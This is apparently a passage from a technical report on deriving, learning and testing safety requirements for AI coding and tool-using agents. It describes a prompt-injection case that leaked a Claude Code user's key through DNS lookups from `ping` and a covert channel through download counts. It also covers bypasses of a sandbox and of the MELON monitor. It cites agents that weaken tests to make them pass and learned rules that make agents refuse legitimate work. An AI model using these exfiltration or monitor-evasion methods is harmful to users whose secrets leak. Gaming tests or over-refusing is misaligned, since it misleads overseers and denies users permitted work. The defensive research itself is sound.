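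The diagram is missing several arrows. None runs from the network back to the gate or the developer, so nobody learns that a lookup has gone out. The gate also gets no information about which files the agent has read. Whoever at Anthropic writes the list of exceptions is a controller above the gate, and the diagram shows no feedback to that person about what the listed commands can do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) reports a similar gap in its reconstruction of a typical AI company's controls from public documents. The documents described lists of permitted commands but did not specify who decides what goes on them.

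The command to analyse is the gate's release of a shell command:

| Heading | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The gate holds back a command that ordinary work requires and that carries no secret | H2 |
| Given | The gate releases, without approval, a command that contacts an unapproved computer after the agent has read a secret | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The gate releases a command whose text has changed since the developer approved it | H1 |
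| Too long or too short | A standing permission to use the network stays in force after the agent has read a secret | H1 |

The recorded leak belongs under "given". The entries under "wrong time or order" and "too long or too short" describe different attacks, which would still work if Anthropic had only removed `ping` from the list. "Too long or too short" applies only to lasting permissions, such as a "don't ask again" button, because releasing a single command is instantaneous.

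The gate could release the wrong command because it approved commands by name, and its list counted `ping` as harmless. It also had no information about the secret. In Embrace The Red's demonstration, the agent extracted the key with text-searching commands rather than its file-reading tool, so even a gate that monitored that tool would have missed it. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, notes that reliable exploitation requires a way to get untrusted content in front of the model, and a source file was enough to do this.

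A secret can also leak when the approval gate for shell commands works correctly. The developer may approve a test run without knowing that one of the tests contacts a server. Or the model may use its web-fetching tool, which does not go through the shell, as in the later leak through huggingface.co. Both scenarios suggest that the gate is the wrong place for the constraint.

### One requirement and what it relies on

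Moving the constraint to the point where traffic leaves the machine gives the following result:

> **Requirement:** No secret the agent can read reaches a computer the developer has not approved to receive it.
>
> **Specification:** Once the agent's tools, or any programs they start, have opened a file on the secrets list, the network gate shall block all their connections and name lookups until the session ends, except those to destinations on the developer's list.

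The specification is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it. The gate blocks without prompting for approval, so a tired developer can't let the key through. If this would also block harmless work, the developer has to extend the list beforehand or start a new session.

The requirement follows only if these assumptions hold:

- Every secret is in a file on the secrets list.
- All traffic from the agent's tools passes through the network gate.
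- The listed destinations do not reveal to others what they receive.
- The agent cannot change either list or the gate.

There is evidence against the first three. Against the first, Embrace The Red also leaked environment variables, settings that a running program keeps in memory and that often include passwords. An attacker could also have the agent copy a key into an ordinary file and send that file in a later session. Against the second, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Claude Code gained a network gate of roughly this kind, which sends outgoing traffic through a program with a list of approved hosts, and that researcher Aonan Guan found two ways around it. The third failed in the huggingface.co leak. According to GitLab, the site counted the agent's requests for an attacker's files as downloads, and the counts served as a covert channel.

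This is a considerable improvement on the FMEA row. The action in that row was to exempt no command that can contact another computer, which requires an engineer to know which commands those are. The network gate stops the lookup whether or not anyone realised that `ping` makes one. It also covers the web tool and the approved test run, and leaves the agent free to use the network until it opens a secret. From the assumptions, the company also knows which facts to keep checking, and the FMEA row had no column for these.

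Hindsight helped here too, though. An analyst who had never heard of DNS leaks could have drawn the same diagram and allowed name lookups as harmless background traffic. STPA requires the analyst to look for ways a secret could leave, but it doesn't identify them.

### A calendar agent that reveals a medical appointment

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) start from STPA and try to derive rules that a program can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send email. A user enters an "STD treatment appointment" for noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees. The agent then emails the colleagues and reveals details of the appointment, even though no attacker is involved.

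To anticipate this, Doshi and colleagues list the people affected and what each of them values, then turn each value into a loss. The user could lose privacy, and the other attendees, who value timely notice, could miss a change. The analyst then looks for behaviour that would cause each loss and decides which losses are worth preventing. This is mainly the first step of STPA. The paper has no control diagram for the agent and does not go through the four headings.

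It derives two requirements. Emails about a changed event shall contain only the essentials (time, location, title and description) and no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it shall promptly notify all other attendees.

The privacy specification makes all details of an event private from people who do not attend it, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may include data that must be kept from its recipient. The user may confirm how private something is. The notification specification requires each call that changes an event to be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

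The privacy specification checks whether Bob is on the appointment's list of attendees, because a program can look that up but can't reliably recognise a "personal reason". Bob isn't on the list, so nothing about the appointment may go to him.

Read literally, however, the specification also forbids the email that Bob needs. The agent chose 3 pm because of the appointment, so the new time derives from private information and counts as private. If the labels are as cautious as they should be, so does anything else the model writes after reading the whole calendar. Doshi and colleagues suggest solutions that include hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or allowing emails that follow an approved template. These would keep the diagnosis out of the email, but Bob would still learn that the user is busy at noon. Most people would accept that, but the specification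 has to make the exception explicit.

### Four tiers, labels on tools and a check in Alloy

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | Example from the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Forbids a flow | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | An email to each attendee follows every change |
| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking | The first notice to each attendee after a change |
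| Confirmation | Leaves the decision to the user | Whether an email may include private information |

A component outside the agent would check every tool call against these tiers before the call runs. This check requires information about what each tool does and how sensitive the data is. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that many agents use to connect to their tools, such descriptions are optional hints that the receiving software should not trust. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to have labels for its capabilities (such as read-only or execute), the confidentiality of its data and whether its output is verified. The component could then block private data from going to any tool that writes to the outside, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

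These labels suit the calendar agent because each of its tools does one thing. A shell can do almost anything, so it would have to be labeled "execute". That label applies equally to `whoami` and `ping`, so it would not have separated the harmless command from the leaking one. The labels also have to be reliable. Doshi and colleagues think a company can trust the labels on its own tools, but would need certification or trusted vendors for tools from elsewhere.

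They tested the rules in Alloy, a logic language for describing systems. The Alloy Analyzer searches every possible trace up to a certain length for one that breaks a stated property. Their model consists of execution steps, tools and messages, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. One property, `private_leak`, is true whenever private data reaches a tool that is not authorised to have it. Without the rules, the Analyzer quickly found traces in which private data reached an external email. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found none, and harmless traces such as creating an event, moving it and informing the participants were still possible.

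Doshi and colleagues conclude that violations "cannot occur with the given tools", which is a little too strong. The search covers only traces up to a limit that they do not state, so it would miss a leak that needs more steps. The result also depends on every label being correct and the rules being enforced. The check did not use a language model, so it can't show whether a real agent would still manage to reschedule meetings under these restrictions. It can, however, find mistakes in the rules themselves with little effort, before anyone has built anything.

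The five-page paper presents a vision, with one small agent as its example, and the leak it describes is hypothetical. Its authors have not yet built the component that would enforce the rules. Once they have, they plan to measure how many risky interactions it covers and how much it bothers users. They limit their claim to agents with a narrow task because they consider it too difficult to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose agents, which Claude Code resembles much more closely.

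### A gate cannot write the email

The mustlist is the weakest of the four tiers. A gate can refuse every other call until the notices have gone out, but, as with payments and confirmations, it can't make the agent send them. Unlike with a payment, though, a program can undo a calendar change, so the specification could require the calendar software to restore the old time if the notices have not gone out within a minute. A tester can check this by stopping the agent after it moves the meeting but before it sends the notices.

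The two specifications can also obstruct each other. Suppose the agent moves the meeting and writes Bob an email that mentions the clinic. The privacy rule blocks the email, and the notification rule blocks every action except sending the email. Unless the model rewords the email to leave out the clinic, the run is stuck after the meeting has already moved. Doshi and colleagues warn that systems often fail when features that are safe separately conflict, and their own rules are an example. An analyst could find this dead end by searching in Alloy for traces in which a required notice has become impossible.

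### Asking the user

The fourth tier relies on a person, as did the fix Embrace The Red proposed for the DNS leak, but a confirmation protects only against what the user can see in it. In the calendar example, the user answered "Yes, sure" when the agent asked about moving the meeting. The leak happened anyway because the agent had asked about the new time and not the email.

STPA treats the user as a controller like any other, so approving a request is a control action that can be unsafe. Here, it is unsafe when the developer approves a command that would send a secret to a stranger. In one scenario, feedback is missing, as with Bob's email. In another, the developer's way of deciding has deteriorated. If a developer gets 200 requests a week and one a year is harmful, "yes" will be the right answer about 10,000 times for each time it is wrong, so reading every request carefully would hardly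 seem worth the time.

Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that too many notifications lead to habituation and "security fatigue", so they propose consulting the user only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. That would help, but if the tools' labels are often "unsure", the requests multiply again. Carlucci and colleagues describe how, over weeks and months, exceptions accumulate and companies drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each of these changes is reasonable but loosens control. The description comes from public documents, not from observation inside a company, so the effect is plausible but its size has not been measured.

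It therefore seems best to treat a confirmation as an assumption and not as part of the specification. A program can fulfil the specification "The gate shows the developer the destination and the data", but "The developer refuses if the data is a secret" is an assumption about a person. A company can measure how often that assumption holds by mixing staged harmful requests into a normal working week and counting the refusals. If developers approve a third of these requests, the confirmation still has some value, but it cannot support a requirement that something never happens.

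### More hazards than anyone can handle

This kind of analysis takes time and expertise that most software teams lack. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to do much of the work for an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Going through all the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they would not have thought of some of the hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

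Fifty hazards is still several times the number Leveson and Thomas consider manageable, and some entries are not hazards in their sense. One entry, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", describes a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of the fifty. Language models have made it easy to produce a long list, but someone still has to decide which entries matter. The position paper does not compare the list with problems that users of such an app have had.

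Using a language model as the analyst also introduces a system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool, whose controllers include the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a report released with unresolved errors and an analysis steered by a tampered system description. An attacker who can plant text in an agent's source files could presumably plant it in the design documents too.

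Carlucci and colleagues point out that human analysts would probably disagree too, drawing different diagrams and finding different hazards from the same sources. They regard this as normal for such methods, which make the analyst's judgements visible without removing them. A team that wants requirements may therefore complete all four steps and still miss the important hazard.

### Constraints without a pass mark

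A constraint from STPA can be sensible but impossible to test. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a company that uses an AI coding agent on its own codebase. One hazard they list is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. They reverse this hazard to get the constraint that safeguards must "match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the model at all times.

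No tester could determine whether a company complies with a requirement that its safeguards match its model's capabilities "at all times". Capabilities and safeguards have no common scale. Tests show only what a model has done so far, which may be less than it can do, and "at all times" would require measuring both continuously. A second constraint requires the system to detect when the model outgrows the safeguards, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. But detecting this requires the same comparison between capabilities and safeguards, which testers have no way to measure.

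Part of the reason is that this is a first constraint, which Leveson and Thomas want to be general so that nobody settles on a solution too early. They expect later steps to make it specific. The same analysis by Carlucci and colleagues contains an unsafe control action that is much closer to a test, in which the company's safety team stops an instance of the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. Once someone chooses a time limit, a timed drill can check whether the team meets it. STPA does not supply the limit, however. For example, the handbook's constraint for aircraft brakes requires them to engage within "TBD seconds" of touchdown, and an engineer has to work out the number from runway length and aircraft weight.

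Carlucci and colleagues identify the switch to a new model as a specific time when the mismatch between model and safeguards is dangerous, because the company's monitoring is still adjusted to the old model. One possible requirement is that no new model version shall receive write access to the codebase until the company has rerun its full set of attack tests with that version and the safeguards have stopped every attack. An auditor can check this by comparing the date of the test report with the access log. This requirement covers less than the original constraint, because a new model may be capable of something that none of the old attacks test for.

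## Safety rules learned from recorded failures

FMEA and STPA both need an analyst who can imagine what might go wrong. A program can instead learn rules from examples. Companies that run agents already collect traces, and people label some of them as safe or unsafe when they approve or reject a tool call or report an accident. The program can then search for a rule that flags the unsafe traces but not the safe ones. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and edits them where they misclassify labeled traces.

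### How AutoSpec edits a rule

AutoSpec builds its rules from predicates, which are small programs that return true or false for a single step of a trace. For example, `destructive_os_inst` is true of a step that deletes files with a command such as `rm -rf`, and `near_danger_zone` is true when a household robot approaches a stove, a knife or a fire. Each kind of agent has a library of 16 to 24 predicates. A rule joins some of them with "and", "or" and "not", and fires on any step where the combination is true. AutoSpec classifies the whole trace as unsafe if a rule fires on even one step, because the people who label traces often know that a run ended badly but not which step caused it.

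AutoSpec uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method for generating programs. One component proposes a program, and another searches for a counterexample, which is an input on which the program violates its specification. Each counterexample constrains the next proposal, and the loop ends when the search finds no more. AutoSpec has no specification, so it checks its rules against the labels instead. Its counterexamples are missed alarms, where the rules are too narrow to fire on an unsafe trace, and false alarms, where the rules are so broad that one fires on a safe trace.

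There are far too many possible edits to try them all. AutoSpec narrows them down with inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical formulas. Given background facts *B*, positive examples *E*⁺ and negative examples *E*⁻, it looks for a hypothesis *H* such that

*B* ∪ *H* ⊨ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁺ and for no *e* in *E*⁻.

The symbol ⊨ means that the example on the right follows from the facts and the hypothesis on the left. In AutoSpec, the background facts record which predicates are true at each step. Missed alarms are the positive examples and false alarms the negative ones. The solver gives priority to hypotheses with fewer predicates, which are less likely to overfit to a few traces.

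The hypothesis only nominates predicates. AutoSpec uses them to generate candidate edits, which can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, drop a condition or add a new branch. It scores every candidate on all the labelled traces and adopts the best one only if it beats the current rules. The main score, F1, depends on the number of unsafe traces that the rules catch (*C*), the number they miss (*M*) and the number of false alarms (*F*):

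F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *M* + *F*)

A perfect set of rules scores 1. AutoSpec breaks ties between candidates by choosing the one whose alarms are more often right, then the one with fewer unresolved counterexamples, then the one with fewer rules.

### Deleting files, except temporary ones

Ma and colleagues illustrate the edits with a rule against destructive commands, which starts as the single predicate `destructive_os_inst`. Suppose there are seven labelled traces (the numbers are invented). In three unsafe traces, the agent deletes the user's login keys, a system file and a home folder. In two safe traces it deletes temporary files, and in the other two it only reads a log. The rule catches all three unsafe traces but also flags the two that delete temporary files, so its F1 score is 6/8, or 0.75.

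The predicate `is_temp_file` is true of both false alarms and of none of the unsafe traces, so AutoSpec tries it as an exception:

`destructive_os_inst` and not `is_temp_file`

This raises F1 to 1, and AutoSpec adopts the edit. Later, someone labels a new trace as unsafe because the agent wiped a project folder with `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that `destructive_os_inst` does not recognise. F1 falls to 6/7, about 0.86. AutoSpec now adds a branch:

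(`destructive_os_inst` and not `is_temp_file`) or `uses_shutil_rmtree`

F1 is 1 again, but the exception for temporary files covers only the part in brackets, so the rule also flags the harmless removal of a temporary folder with `shutil.rmtree`. It will keep doing so until someone records such a case and labels it safe.

### The test on 291 traces

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces of an agent that runs Python code, 91 of them unsafe, and 100 traces of simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe. AutoSpec raised F1 from 0.698 with the experts' rules to 0.980 for code, and from 0.493 to 0.933 for robots. The experts' rules for code raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe trace. Their rules for robots raised no false alarms but missed 35 unsafe traces. A language model that classified the traces after seeing five examples of each kind scored 0.813 for code and 0.881 for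 robots.

Without logic programming, AutoSpec reached an F1 of only 0.203 on code. That search started from a deliberately weak rule that never fired, so the figure probably exaggerates how much logic programming would help a company that already has decent rules. The robot search started from the experts' rules and reached 0.758 without logic programming. Logic programming made both searches slower, but they still finished in about 20 seconds or less.

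Ten practitioners compared AutoSpec's rules with the language model's explanations in four cases, rating both from 1 to 5. They rated the rules 4.97 for interpretability and the explanations 3.45. The rules also scored higher on how easily someone could improve them (4.83 against 2.73) and on trust (4.80 against 2.77). The practitioners saw the correct label next to each explanation, so the ratings show that people find such rules readable, but not whether they would notice a wrong one.

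The main F1 figures are less reliable than they look. Ma and colleagues describe them as results on held-out traces, which AutoSpec did not learn from. But in every robot row, the caught and missed traces add up to 52, the number of unsafe robot traces in the whole dataset. AutoSpec's scores also match, to three decimal places, its scores on the traces it learned from. For code, the counts imply 38 unsafe traces in the other methods' rows and 48 in AutoSpec's, so the rows do not seem to come from the same test.

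The safe code traces are also a problem because they came from a language model prompted to write harmless versions of the dangerous tasks that would not trigger the security predicates. A rule made of those predicates will therefore tend not to flag them. The prompts did not fully succeed, since there were still 31 false alarms, but real developers don't try to avoid the predicates, and their harmless work probably looks more like an attack.

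In a separate, more convincing experiment, AutoSpec learned rules from a random 70% of the tasks. The rules scored 0.957 on the remaining code tasks and 0.842 on the remaining robot tasks. On the robot tasks, one alarm in five was false, and the rules missed one unsafe trace in nine. The unsafe code traces came from 25 categories with up to four traces each, so a random split would put most held-out traces in categories that also appeared in the training data. The learned rules therefore seem to carry over to similar incidents, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether they work on new kinds.

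### AIR writes a guardrail after each incident

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) also derives rules from failures, but states them in plain language. After a tool call, the agent checks for an incident using conditions that a developer wrote for that tool. If it finds one, it first limits the damage, for example by deleting a sensitive file that it copied into an unprotected folder. It then writes a guardrail for future runs. In this example, the guardrail blocks any step where the "plan suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders". The agent checks each new plan against its guardrails before acting.

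With agents running on GPT-5, AIR detected more than 90% of incidents, and more than 95% of its guardrails prevented the same incident from recurring. Xiao and colleagues also ran a fixed set of tasks three times, and AIR could add or refine guardrails along the way:

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrails at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
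| Household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine guardrails were enough for 54 incidents, so most of them must cover more than one. But every round used the same tasks, which makes the experiment a large regression test. By round 2, AIR could already have written a guardrail for every incident it needed to prevent.

Xiao and colleagues also ran 85 safe tasks, and AIR did not mistake any of them for an incident. These tasks tested AIR's incident detection, not the guardrails it learned from incidents. A guardrail that blocked all file copying would have done equally well in both experiments, although it would make a coding agent nearly useless.

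### Plain language or fixed predicates

AIR's guardrail against copying system files applies to any method of copying, including unanticipated ones, whereas AutoSpec's rule covers only the ways of deleting files that its predicates detect. However, a predicate that inspects a command returns the same result every time, and a tester can check it without running a language model. AIR's guardrail relies on a model to judge whether a plan "suggests copying files", and the model may judge the same plan differently if the wording changes.

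Prompt injection makes this worse, because in AIR the agent judges its own plan. An attacker who has persuaded the agent to copy a file may also persuade it that no guardrail applies, much as a short phrase misled most of Ray's judges. The plan may also leave out what a command does. For example, "Check whether the server responds" accurately describes a `ping`, even one that sends out a key.

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, compared the two kinds of rule directly. A language model studied recorded failures and wrote either fixed rules that check each action or a plain-language policy that the agent reads before acting. The researchers then measured attack success rates on tasks that they had not used for learning:

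| Attack | No defence | Fixed rules | Plain-language policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 53.0% | 16.9% |
| Instructions hidden in content | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| False entries in the agent's memory | 63.9% | 30.8% | 32.7% |
| Malicious add-on | 60.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% |
| Request that the attacker keeps rewriting | 36.1% | 32.5% | 27.7% |
| Request spread over several messages | 30.9% | 26.5% | 4.8% |

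The policy did better against every attack except false memories, where the two were about equal. But when the attack was hidden in content, agents with the policy completed only 6.7% of their users' tasks, compared with 24.2% without a defence and 24.0% with fixed rules. The policy may have stopped some of these attacks by stopping the work altogether. Against malicious add-ons, however, agents with the policy completed 90.6% of tasks, up from 49.3% without a defence.

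A company could use a plain-language policy so that fewer attacks reach its gate, and keep fixed rules for actions that must never happen.

### Rules that fit past incidents too closely or too loosely

A program that learns from incidents can overfit, producing rules that match the recorded cases but fail on new ones. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) presents a system that turns harmful traces into plain-language policies, but acknowledges that the policies may not cover attacks very different from past failures. Xiao and colleagues found a similar problem when they had GPT-5 write the conditions for detecting incidents. A condition about putting a metal fork in a microwave misses other dangerous objects, while a broader one about microwaves causing fires makes false alarms more likely.

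A rule can also be much broader than the incident behind it. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested *Self-Evolving Defense* on an agent that manages a workplace chat service. After the system learned from one additional incident, the agent completed 18 of 50 related legitimate requests, down from all 50. It still blocked the original attack, so a team that measured only attack success would have missed the problem. Checking new rules against harmless requests before adopting them allowed the agent to complete some of the legitimate requests again. In some of the remaining failures, the model refused even though the rule was correctly worded.

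In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) provide a more demanding test than AIR's three rounds. They condensed 461 failures of coding agents into 15 plain-language rules. Each rule states when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions and what to do instead. They ran Claude Code, with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, three times on each of 100 separate tasks. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as weakening a test to make it pass, fell from 69.0% without the rules to 26.7% with them. The share of completely correct runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs with the rules, which it never did without them. The rules were only advice to the agent, and no gate enforced them.

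Recorded failures do not determine how broad a rule should be, so whoever writes the rule has to choose. Ruan and colleagues had several language models write defences against false memories, giving each the same number of rounds. With Claude Opus 4.6's defence, agents completed 85.3% of their users' tasks during attacks. With GPT-5.5's defence, they completed 7.2%, although that defence also blocked fewer attacks.

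A model may even write a rule for a failure that never happened. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal and told them to remove the failures. When the records contained a harmless pattern that resembled a rule from familiar board games, the models added a guard against an imaginary violation in 15 of 60 runs. Such a guard blocks nothing, so it doesn't affect the score, and judging rules by score alone gives no reason to remove it. Requiring a confirmed failure for each new guard kept the imaginary ones out. AutoSpec has some protection against imaginary guards, because an edit must improve the score and ties go to the smaller set of rules.

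### A requirement or a better patch?

"No destructive commands except on temporary files" looks like a requirement because it doesn't mention any particular attack text and a program can check it at every step. The first forbidden command completes a bad prefix, so a gate can enforce the rule. The rule is better than a patch that blocks one command.

But a learned rule can test only the conditions that its predicates can express. If every predicate has the same value for a harmful step and a harmless one, no combination of predicates can separate them, however many traces the program has. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) shows this effect with hand-written rules for shell and cloud commands. Adding more rules raised accuracy on unseen commands from 48% to 56%, but accuracy did not change in three categories where harmful and harmless commands look alike, such as database queries. Language models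 that judged the commands were about 84% accurate overall.

Ma and colleagues' main example resembles the DNS leak. A rule against network calls misses a script that sends credentials out indirectly, because the predicate `net_call` does not cover the method the script uses. AutoSpec catches the script with two other predicates, one for reading credentials and one for contacting an outside host. This works only because someone had already added them to the library. To catch the DNS leak, whoever wrote the outside-host predicate would also have had to think of including name lookups.

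Timing is also a problem. In the example, the two predicates are true at different steps, but Ma and colleagues define a rule as firing only if its whole condition is true at one step. The learned rule would therefore miss the trace it came from unless the credentials predicate stays true after the file has been read. Predicates can account for a run's history, but an engineer has to know that the history matters and write them that way.

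A learned rule also has no link to a loss. A rule compiled from a written policy at least starts from somebody's intention, but AutoSpec starts from labels. F1 gives a stolen key the same weight as an unnecessary warning. Suppose a coding agent flags every command that contacts another computer, catching 50 harmful commands but also flagging 1,000 harmless pings, which developers approve. F1 is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. An exception for `ping` raises F1 to 1, so AutoSpec adopts the exception that made the DNS leak possible.

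Suppose an attacker steals a key through `ping`, and someone labels the trace unsafe. With the exception, the rule catches 50 harmful commands and misses one, for an F1 of about 0.99. Without it, the rule catches all 51 but raises 1,000 false alarms, and F1 drops back to 0.09. AutoSpec therefore keeps the exception unless some predicate separates the leaking ping from the harmless ones.

Ma and colleagues can reply that the leaking ping remains in the results as an unresolved counterexample, and that such counterexamples show where the library needs a new predicate. This is an advantage over a list of patches, which doesn't show what it fails to cover. But it works only for failures that someone has noticed. In the DNS leak, the developer saw nothing unusual and would have had no reason to label the trace unsafe. Red teams can supply these labels, which makes their findings more useful to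 a learning program than many more routine approvals.

The leftover trace shows that a predicate is missing but not which one, so an engineer still has to find the enabling condition by experiment and write a predicate for it. Language models can write such checks, but the checks need to be audited. In *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write guardrails as programs, and on average more than 20% of the new programs contained security flaws before an audit.

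A learned rule on its own is still a patch, though a better one. It could contain the same condition as a requirement derived with STPA, for example that an agent which has read a secret must not contact an unlisted computer, but it doesn't include the assumptions behind that condition. If the company adds a web-fetching tool, an engineer with the STPA analysis knows that the requirement assumes all traffic passes through the gate, and can check whether the new tool's traffic does. If it doesn't, an engineer with only the learned rule may not find out until someone records a leak.

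## Testing whether an agent meets a requirement

A requirement needs evidence, whether an engineer derived it with STPA or a program learned it from traces. The one derived from the DNS leak is that no secret the agent can read reaches a computer the developer has not approved to receive it. To meet it, a network gate cuts off all unlisted destinations, for name lookups too, once the agent's tools have opened a file on the secrets list. A company that has built such a gate can gather four kinds of evidence about it:

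| Evidence | What the tester does | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Plants the original source file again and watches the attacker's name server | This text no longer gets the key out |
| Adaptive attack | Gives a skilled attacker the gate's code, both lists and time to try new routes | This attacker found no way out with this much effort |
| Exhaustive check | Has a program search every sequence of steps, up to some length, in a simplified model of the system | The rules have no gap that the model can express within that length |
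| Enforcement | Puts the gate in the path of all traffic and checks its logic | No traffic through the gate breaks the rule, whatever the language model writes |

Replaying recorded attacks takes little effort, but a version of Claude Code would also pass if the only change were removing `ping` from the list. Mao and colleagues tested their repairs with recorded attacks, so their test had the same limitation.

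The model for an exhaustive check can be very small. Suppose it has one secrets file, one ordinary file, one listed and one unlisted destination, and an agent that can open a file, copy text into a file or connect to a destination. A program that tries every sequence of up to six steps within one session finds no leak. If the engineer allows the agent to start a new session, which resets the gate, the program finds a leak in five steps. The agent opens the secrets file, copies the key into the ordinary file, starts a new session, opens the ordinary file and connects to the unlisted destination. As with the Alloy check of the calendar agent, the result depends on how accurately the model describes the system. If the engineer leaves out sessions, or forgets that a name lookup is a kind of connection, the check passes a gate that leaks.

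Because the rule is a safety property, a gate can enforce it without relying on the language model. A tester can therefore leave the model out and send the gate prepared connections before and after opening a secrets file. The assumptions behind the gate remain uncertain, especially that all traffic passes through it. Adaptive attackers are probably the best check on those assumptions, since they will look for one that is false.

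### Writing the requirement as a repeatable test

Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, describe how to turn a requirement into a repeatable test. The tester writes the requirement as a contract, a condition that a program can check on a single step or on the trace so far. One example requires a verification step shortly before any tool call with side effects. When a run breaks a contract, the program reports the first step that broke it and saves what it needs to replay the run.

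For the DNS leak, the contract could be the network gate's rule. The trace then has to include file access and network traffic as well as tool calls, because a shell command can also read a key. A contract that checks the traffic's destination is safer than one that looks for the key in the traffic, because an attacker can encode the key.

The tester then searches for a run that breaks the contract. Paduraru and colleagues propose making small, realistic changes to the inputs and environment until a fixed budget runs out. For example, the tester might reword an email or make a service time out. Each failure becomes a regression test, stored with the changes that produced it. They also want testers to track which contracts and kinds of tool call the tests have covered.

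An exact replay helps an engineer find the fault, but it only repeats the old model's choices. To test a new version, the tester has to let the model choose again many times. Paduraru and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how many violations such a search would find for a given budget.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the agent breaks the contract in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still compatible with *n* clean runs at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

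(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 1%. It may be much lower, or zero, but the runs do not show that.

If each try succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the true rate equals the upper bound from testing, an attacker who makes as many tries as the tester did has, by definition, a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting an attacker with 100 tries to a 1% chance of success requires a rate of about one in 10,000, and showing that takes about 30,000 clean runs. The pass mark of 1,000 runs suggested earlier for the command runner only lowers the bound to 0.3%.

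Independent trials are also hard to get. Running the same planted text 300 times on the same task mostly measures how random the agent is, and 300 rewordings of one idea are not much better. A more serious problem is that *p* is a rate for the attacks in the test, and an attacker who has seen the defence will send different ones.

### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks that could adapt to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

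In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed some texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. In one version, the attacker was a language model that the researchers trained on its own successes. In another, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. A third used the target model's internal gradients. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. Nasr and colleagues made the usual assumption in security research that attackers know the defence's design and have plenty of computing power.

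Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which agents do office work while some tool results contain planted instructions. Its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the rewriting attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the rewriting attack 96%.

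A defence called MELON shows why a fixed set of attacks can't find such weaknesses. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection, and MELON raises an alarm. The rewriting attack got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence. Once the attacker had a description of it, the attacker soon added a note telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the instructions, and the success rate rose to 95%. A test set written before MELON existed would not have included that note.

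Automated attacks alone are not enough either. On a selected set of scenarios, the rewriting attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the best an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They did not measure how much effort each successful attack took, so their results do not show how many real attackers could manage it.

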